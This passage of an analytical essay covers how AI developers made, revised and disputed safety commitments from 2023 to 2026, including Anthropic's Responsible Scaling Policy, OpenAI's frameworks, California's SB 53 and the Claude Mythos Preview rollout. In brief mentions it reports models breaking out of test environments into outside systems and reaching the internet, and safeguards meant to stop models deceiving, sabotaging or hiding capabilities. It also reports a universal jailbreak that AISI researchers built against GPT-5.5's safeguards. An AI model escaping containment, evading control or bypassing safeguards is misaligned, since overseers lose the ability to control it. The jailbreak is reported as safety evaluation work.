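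But Google opened the trial to anyone, and calling the model experimental did not make it less useful to someone seeking help with a cyberattack. The White House commitments cover significant public releases and make no exception for experimental ones. If they did, any company could avoid reporting by calling its model experimental. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market quickly and look into its safety later.

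Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is considered. Google had promised the White House a report on every significant new model within scope. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more powerful than GPT-4 and, according to Google, also ahead of its 2025 competitors, so the promise covered it on either reading of "currently". If a report is due when the model is released, this one came 22 days late. The companies never wrote down that deadline, but it is the natural reading, because people need to know about a model's dangers when deciding whether to use it. In October 2023, Google also agreed to follow a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, which includes a similar promise to report on advanced systems.

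The case under the Seoul commitments is weaker than PauseAI suggests. Google had promised to assess the risks before deployment, and it said it had done so. PauseAI accuses it only of violating the spirit of that promise. PauseAI also says Google "explicitly violated" the promise to explain how governments are involved, because Google would not tell reporters whether AISI had tested the model. That complaint is reasonable, but Google could reply that it had promised to explain how it generally works with governments, not to answer questions about each model by a certain date. Google named AISI five months after the release.

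Google seems to have broken its reporting promise to the White House for three weeks and then kept it rather poorly. There is no evidence that it skipped the testing.

By then a change of government had weakened Google's commitments, because the new American administration had little interest in enforcing them. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in February that policies for growth should come first. The commitments were separate from that order, and no American regulation had replaced them.

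The strongest reaction came from 60 British lawmakers, who called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter that PauseAI published in August. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a signatory, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model and give the test dates. These were good requests, but they covered points the Seoul text had left open. If the companies had agreed in 2024 on what deployment meant and when reports were due, Google could not have used the word "experimental" as a defence.

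A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. Google faced no penalty. The MP or peer who asked Narayan the question in January 2026 wrote that Google had since given AISI early access to Gemini 3. The letter may have helped, but Google had also shared earlier versions of Gemini with the institute, so it may have just returned to its usual practice.

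OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and researchers criticised Meta's card for Llama 4 as too short. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it was "not a frontier model" and that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini beat it on many tests. This is a better defence than Google's, because both the White House and the Seoul commitments covered only the most advanced models. But that limit means a company can release a very capable model without a report as long as a slightly better one exists.

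### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well companies kept their promises in general, which individual disputes do not show. They studied all 16 companies that had signed by then: the original seven, the eight from September 2023, and Apple, which joined in 2024. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and gave each company points for what it had publicly disclosed about meeting them.

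The companies scored just over 50% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, even though it had been criticised for late reports, which suggests that some of the others had disclosed little. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

Wang and colleagues scored what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well could still score zero if it didn't describe its security. Companies have some reason not to publish details of their defences, which would help a thief, and they had not promised the White House that they would. But the result shows that for most companies, the public had no way to tell whether they were keeping the promise. This matters a great deal for agreements not to release models, because a thief or a careless employee can release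 a model that its developer intends to withhold.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their public commitments, in enough detail for others to verify. For security, a company could let an independent auditor inspect its defences and publish only the conclusion.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The American government returned to voluntary promises on 29 September 2026, when Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The accord followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got into outside computer systems during tests.

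Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
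2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The board committee could make directors harder to bypass, because they would hear regularly from auditors. Helen Toner complained that OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Outside audits are also better than companies only checking themselves, although the companies will hire the auditors.

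But none of the four layers prevents a company from releasing a model. A company could monitor a model, find serious problems, report them to the board and release the model while still fixing them. The public also gets less from the Accord than from the older promises.

| | White House, 2023 | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | For major releases | In general terms | For frontier models | Monitoring during training and deployment |
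| Role for outsiders | Red-teaming by experts | Testing by governments | As the company finds appropriate | Auditing the company's controls |
| Public report | For significant releases, with no deadline | None | Yes, except for sensitive information | Not in the four layers |
| Promise not to release | None | None | If the company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | Not in the four layers |

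The Accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but they did not say when or under what conditions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei described the Accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A moral obligation has some force, because a company that signs at the White House would look bad if it then did nothing. But Google had also made public commitments in 2023 and 2024, and the embarrassment over Gemini 2.5 Pro did it very little harm.

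According to Mascellino, the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. Until those standards exist, each outside auditor and the company it is checking will have to decide together what counts as adequate control.

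## Companies' own conditions for release, and how they were changed or disputed

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, and both have since rewritten them. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made complaints in February and September 2026 accusing OpenAI of breaking this law.

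### How a framework gates a release

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are still too unreliable to be much use to an attacker.

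A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic would test for these abilities during training. Anthropic could continue training a model that reached ASL-3 only if criminals and terrorists were unlikely to get past its security and steal the weights. Anthropic could release the model only after leading experts had tried and failed to get serious help with an attack from it. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

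Anthropic couldn't test a model continuously, so it built in a margin. It would run the tests whenever a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold, and it aimed to make them trigger while the model would still need six times as much computing power to become dangerous. If the margin held, a model that only just avoided triggering one test would trigger the next before it became dangerous, because its computing power would have grown fourfold at most. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't predict the margin with any confidence, and it dropped the figure.

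OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which followed in December 2023, works similarly. OpenAI tests each new model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High or Critical threshold in one of these areas needs the matching safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model.

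### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 nobody knew what safeguards a much more powerful model would need, so Anthropic left the higher levels undefined and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This meant it would write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained a model beyond the ASL-3 threshold. Otherwise it might build an ASL-4 model without knowing it.

In October 2024 Anthropic redefined the levels to describe sets of safeguards instead of models. It dropped the promise in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 31 March 2025. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so tying tests to levels added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic recorded the decision in the policy's changelog, but its website summary mentioned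 the new promise but not the old one.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, on 22 May 2025, less than eight weeks later. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had not done what it promised in 2023. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4.

This reply is partly right. Version 2.1 has a threshold for models that could bring a team of junior biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme, and another for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. But the 2023 promise also covered tests that would warn of an approaching ASL-4 model, and the policy didn't set these out. Anthropic's other defence was that it had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, and had applied them as a precaution because it could not rule out the need.

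Anthropic made a smaller change eight days before the launch, when version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. The policy now excluded all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That may be correct, but the timing invites suspicion because the standard was about to apply to a released model for the first time.

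### Lower safeguards if a competitor has none

In 2023 Anthropic rejected the idea that careless competitors could justify lower standards. It wrote in a footnote that its models must not pose a catastrophic risk "just because other language models" did. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state's AI programme being about to cause a global catastrophe. In that case, it would consult governments before loosening its rules.

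By March 2025 the exception was much wider. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk to the world, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It said that if it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

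OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The argument for these clauses is fairly good when the danger is misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from an unguarded model, OpenAI's refusal to help achieves little. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself, because each additional model that might escape its developer's control adds its own risk.

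The clauses also let one careless developer give all the others a reason to lower their safeguards, so the unilateralist's curse applies to safeguards as well as releases.

### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic once called its promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The industry-wide measures are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

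Anthropic (2026) explained that the test results were far less clear than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high either, and better studies took so long that stronger models were out before the studies were finished. Such results were too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by this stage, but the American government had put growth and competitiveness first.

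Some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. And if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast AI development went.

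Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him as saying the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But his point is probably the best argument for the change, because outsiders can spot a rewritten policy more easily than a misjudged test.

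However, Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is hardest, and Anthropic no longer makes the promise for that situation. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Unlike Anthropic, Gallagher thinks the policy failed because it bound only one company.

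Anthropic still promises to delay models in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, as long as it keeps its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
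| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The promises to delay cover only models that Anthropic calls highly capable, which in version 3.0 meant roughly those that could double the speed of AI progress. The second row resembles the rule from the release game, in which each developer withholds as long as the other does. In the game, each developer knows what the other has done, but Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The last row follows from the other three and also describes the present market fairly well.

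Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would not pause in any other case. Anthropic clarified in April that it was free to pause in other cases, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) it wrote that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to give researchers time to develop new protections. He said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). OpenAI had also slowed GPT-6 Astra in August because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

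So both companies have held models back while competition was intense, which counts against the most cynical view of the 2026 rewrite. But Anthropic's delay, like its 2022 decision about Claude, is a case of withholding, so competitors can't rely on it when deciding whether to hold back their own models.

Anthropic also replaced some of its old commitments with public goals, which it grades itself on. One goal was to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders the company pays to do this. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Goals like this can clearly lead a company to do the work, though this one did not require Anthropic to give up any sales.

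### When a revision is a breach

A company can usually change a promise without breaking it if the company said from the start how it would make changes, follows that procedure, and makes the change before the promise falls due. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed changes if the board of directors approved them after consulting an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic published them before they took effect.

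By this standard, Anthropic did not commit a breach when it withdrew its promise to pause. It published the new text and its reasons, and wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless competitors carried on. The change is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds, though the Seoul text also let companies revise their approaches. People who joined, funded or trusted Anthropic because of the original promise still have a reasonable complaint.

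The promise to define ASL-4 is harder to judge because it had to be met during training, not at release. If Opus 4 crossed the ASL-3 threshold in training before 31 March 2025, while the promise was still in force, Anthropic may have been obliged to provide the tests. Otherwise it had no such obligation. The public doesn't know whether or when Opus 4 crossed the threshold, or whether Anthropic's security already met the older wording of the security standard. If it did, the change to that standard made no practical difference, but if it didn't, the change allowed Opus 4 to come out on time.

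The clearest breaches are small ones that Anthropic reported itself. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that neither lapse had created much risk. It also extended the deadline for testing from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to rush.

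Release conditions can be disputed even when they set a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI had not revised the rule, but argued that it did not apply to a programming model. Gallagher objects that programming models increasingly act on their own, and that models which do so are if anything harder to control. The release broke the rule unless xAI's framework contained an exception for programming models.

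Google's framework sets a vaguer condition, requiring new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and the new version scored 84.6% on a puzzle benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its tests of the older model covered the update, then said it had run additional tests. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google may have run the tests but failed to publish the results.

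### What SB 53 requires

Frameworks like Anthropic's became a model for legislation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about whether they are complying.

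The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that the California Attorney General enforces the law. The Midas Project can therefore complain but can't sue. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally. Developers send summaries of these assessments to the state, which keeps them confidential.

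SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties but lets the company choose what to promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and change it when necessary.

Companies responded by writing separate documents to comply with the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It has no binding safeguards, and Gallagher considers it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without changing the document it had written to satisfy the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet "the baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe. It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

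### GPT-5.3-Codex and "long-range autonomy"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which means that it might enable serious cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, models with high cybersecurity risk need safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

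OpenAI replied that it had to apply the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, either in tests or in the judgement of the company's experts.

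Several outsiders who read the framework did not find it ambiguous, including Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI wrote the rule and could have revised it before the launch. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies revise their own rules.

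Even on OpenAI's reading, the release was proper only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) promoted the model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That doesn't settle whether the model has long-range autonomy, because a programmer may be supervising those tasks.

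OpenAI has a more cautious policy for such doubts. It wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. If it had applied this policy to the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have needed the safeguards.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny any investigation, so the public could not tell whether anyone with the power to act on the complaint was doing so. Fortune (2026) reported in July that safety experts were again questioning OpenAI's use of the same safeguards. That month OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

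### GPT-6 Astra and the missing assessments

The September complaint concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had written for SB 53. It lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It describes tiers 1 to 3 for each risk except manipulation. A model in the top tier for loss of control could outperform leading experts on most complex projects and might evade human control without anyone being able to tell.

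OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tier for any of them. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. If a court found three violations, the penalty could reach $3 million.

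OpenAI's promise was narrower than the complaint suggests. It wrote: "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers." This lets OpenAI skip the tiers when it thinks they are unsuitable, and it did not promise to publish a tier for each model. It also described most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory. A complaint based only on the missing tiers would probably be weak.

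The missing assessment of loss of control is more serious. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and that it would "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" when it launches a model. It published results under the Preparedness Framework, where it rated Astra Critical, the highest category, for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project points out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control. Unless OpenAI published one elsewhere, it does not seem to have done what it said it would.

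OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. In this response, OpenAI did not say where to find the assessment. Three weeks before the complaint, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI was asking California to add rules to SB 53, which the company presented as a way to raise safety standards across the industry.

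### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, also grades AI companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that, in the results for July 2026, the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier promises to pause development if their models reached dangerous thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still ranked first of the nine companies, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

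Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies completed. A company that does good work in private could therefore get a poor grade, which was also possible in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments.

The institute has also campaigned for years for stronger action on extreme risks, and the panel included prominent researchers who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell. That is a reason to be careful with the grades, which depend on how much weight the reviewers give to different dangers. It matters less for the finding about promises to pause, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks. Anthropic has also confirmed its change and given its reasons.

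Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, arguing that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Customers can also remove those controls. Mistral was objecting to its own grade, and it was not one of the four companies that the reviewers accused of retreating from a promise to pause.

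## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: withheld by its developer, matched by a rival, then stopped by a government

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic shared it only with organisations that would use it for defence. By the end of April, OpenAI had a public model with similar scores on British government tests. In June, Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to keep foreigners from using them, and Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide.

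### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks of use, it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

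According to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), Anthropic had mostly been making its models smarter and better at programming, and their ability to attack software was an unplanned result. Other developers were therefore likely to have models with the same ability soon, whether they wanted it or not. Sam Altman was already saying that OpenAI had seen similar results with its own coding model.

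Anthropic expected these abilities to spread, possibly to less careful developers, and wanted the owners of important software to fix its flaws first. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous answers. OpenAI had similarly delayed the release of GPT-2, though with much less evidence for its fears.

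The public already knew about the model by then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, writes that Anthropic had accidentally made public a draft blog post about it in March, and that shares in several security companies fell by between 5% and 11% after Fortune reported on it. Some people again suspected a publicity stunt. Altman, who was not a neutral judge, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing".

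### Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared the model through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and agreed to share what they learned as far as they were able. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay, and promised a public report within 90 days.

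Like OpenAI with GPT-3, Anthropic could charge for access to Mythos Preview without releasing its weights. Anthropic disclosed in a report on the model's risks that its staff also used it heavily for programming and generating data.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. The slow part was now the work that followed. People still had to confirm each flaw, tell the software's maintainers and write a fix, and none of that had sped up nearly as much. A head start of a few weeks is therefore less useful than one might expect from the number of flaws found.

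It is also hard to say how many of the flaws could not have been found without Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's clearest advance was in turning known flaws into working attacks.

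Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was extending the scheme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged Anthropic in the spring not to broaden access, though Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of work with the American government and others.

### Outsiders with access on the first day

A handful of people in a private online chat group were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg first reported this, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises its story. One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group got in through a contractor's computing environment. They reportedly kept using the model for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks.

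Anthropic said it was investigating. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reported that the company had found no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

The group gained access to the model, which is much less serious than a leak of its weights. Nobody is known to have copied the model, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which Meta could not do to people who had downloaded LLaMA. The contractor very probably broke a duty to Anthropic, although the terms of the contract are not public.

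David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. If each of 3,000 people had the one-in-1,000 chance of leaking used above for LLaMA, at least one leak would be about 95% likely. Lindner also said that if a random chat group had got in, China must have done so already. That may be true, but the only evidence he offered was the group's success.

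### GPT-5.5 and the simulated network

Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached roughly the same level. Anyone could already use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. An AI system starts with no passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,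 while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

GPT-5.5 finished in two attempts out of ten, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI also gave both models shorter puzzles that required them to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. On the hardest of these, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%.

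Ten attempts are too few to rank two models this close together. If both had the same one-in-four chance of finishing on any attempt, their totals out of ten would still differ by at least one about 79% of the time.

AISI warned against reading too much into either model's success. The simulated network had no security staff, no monitoring and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The results show that both models could take over a small, poorly protected network once someone had given them a way in, but not that either could take over a well-defended one.

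A further weakness in the comparison emerged in May. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while Project Glasswing's partners had a stronger one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version.

| AISI test | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 6 of 10 | Finished 2 of 10, and 3 of 10 in the May report |
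| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Never finished | Finished 3 of 10 | Never finished |

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with wide margins of error on both. By that measure, OpenAI was still four or five months behind.

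OpenAI closed most of that gap by the end of June. In its own tests, its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, where models have to build attacks on known flaws in a web browser's code. Mythos Preview had scored 74.2%. OpenAI took less than 12 weeks to come close on this test, so Anthropic's forecast was too long even on the less dramatic reading of the evidence.

### What GPT-5.5's safeguards changed

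OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5, which was supposed to refuse to help with attacks, so a criminal who opened ChatGPT in May did not simply get the model that AISI had scored. OpenAI offered a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to defenders it had vetted. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* contrasted this with Anthropic's approach of giving the public no version of its model.

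OpenAI's approach depends on its safeguards working, but AISI's researchers needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole class of requests. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

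Sceptics pointed out that the release of GPT-5.5 led to no obvious catastrophe, and The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could perhaps have skipped its extra caution. It also raised the possibility that Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The lack of an obvious catastrophe is weaker evidence than it looks, because the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic was withholding was better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks. But because OpenAI was less cautious than Anthropic, defenders clearly had less time than Anthropic had planned for.

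OpenAI broke no agreement by releasing GPT-5.5. It had never promised anyone that it would withhold such a model from the public, and it had been working on its own models before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had invited other developers to help set industry standards, but the invitation did not bind them to anything. The release resembled the students' replication of GPT-2, except that OpenAI had not been trying to copy another model.

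### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the order of 12 June

Anthropic partly ended its own restraint after nine weeks, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how recently the company had thought no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once it could do so safely, so this release was not a breach either. On the same day, it launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for Glasswing partners only.

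Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block answers that could help an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so someone who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. Before the launch, testers from the American government, AISI and private companies spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

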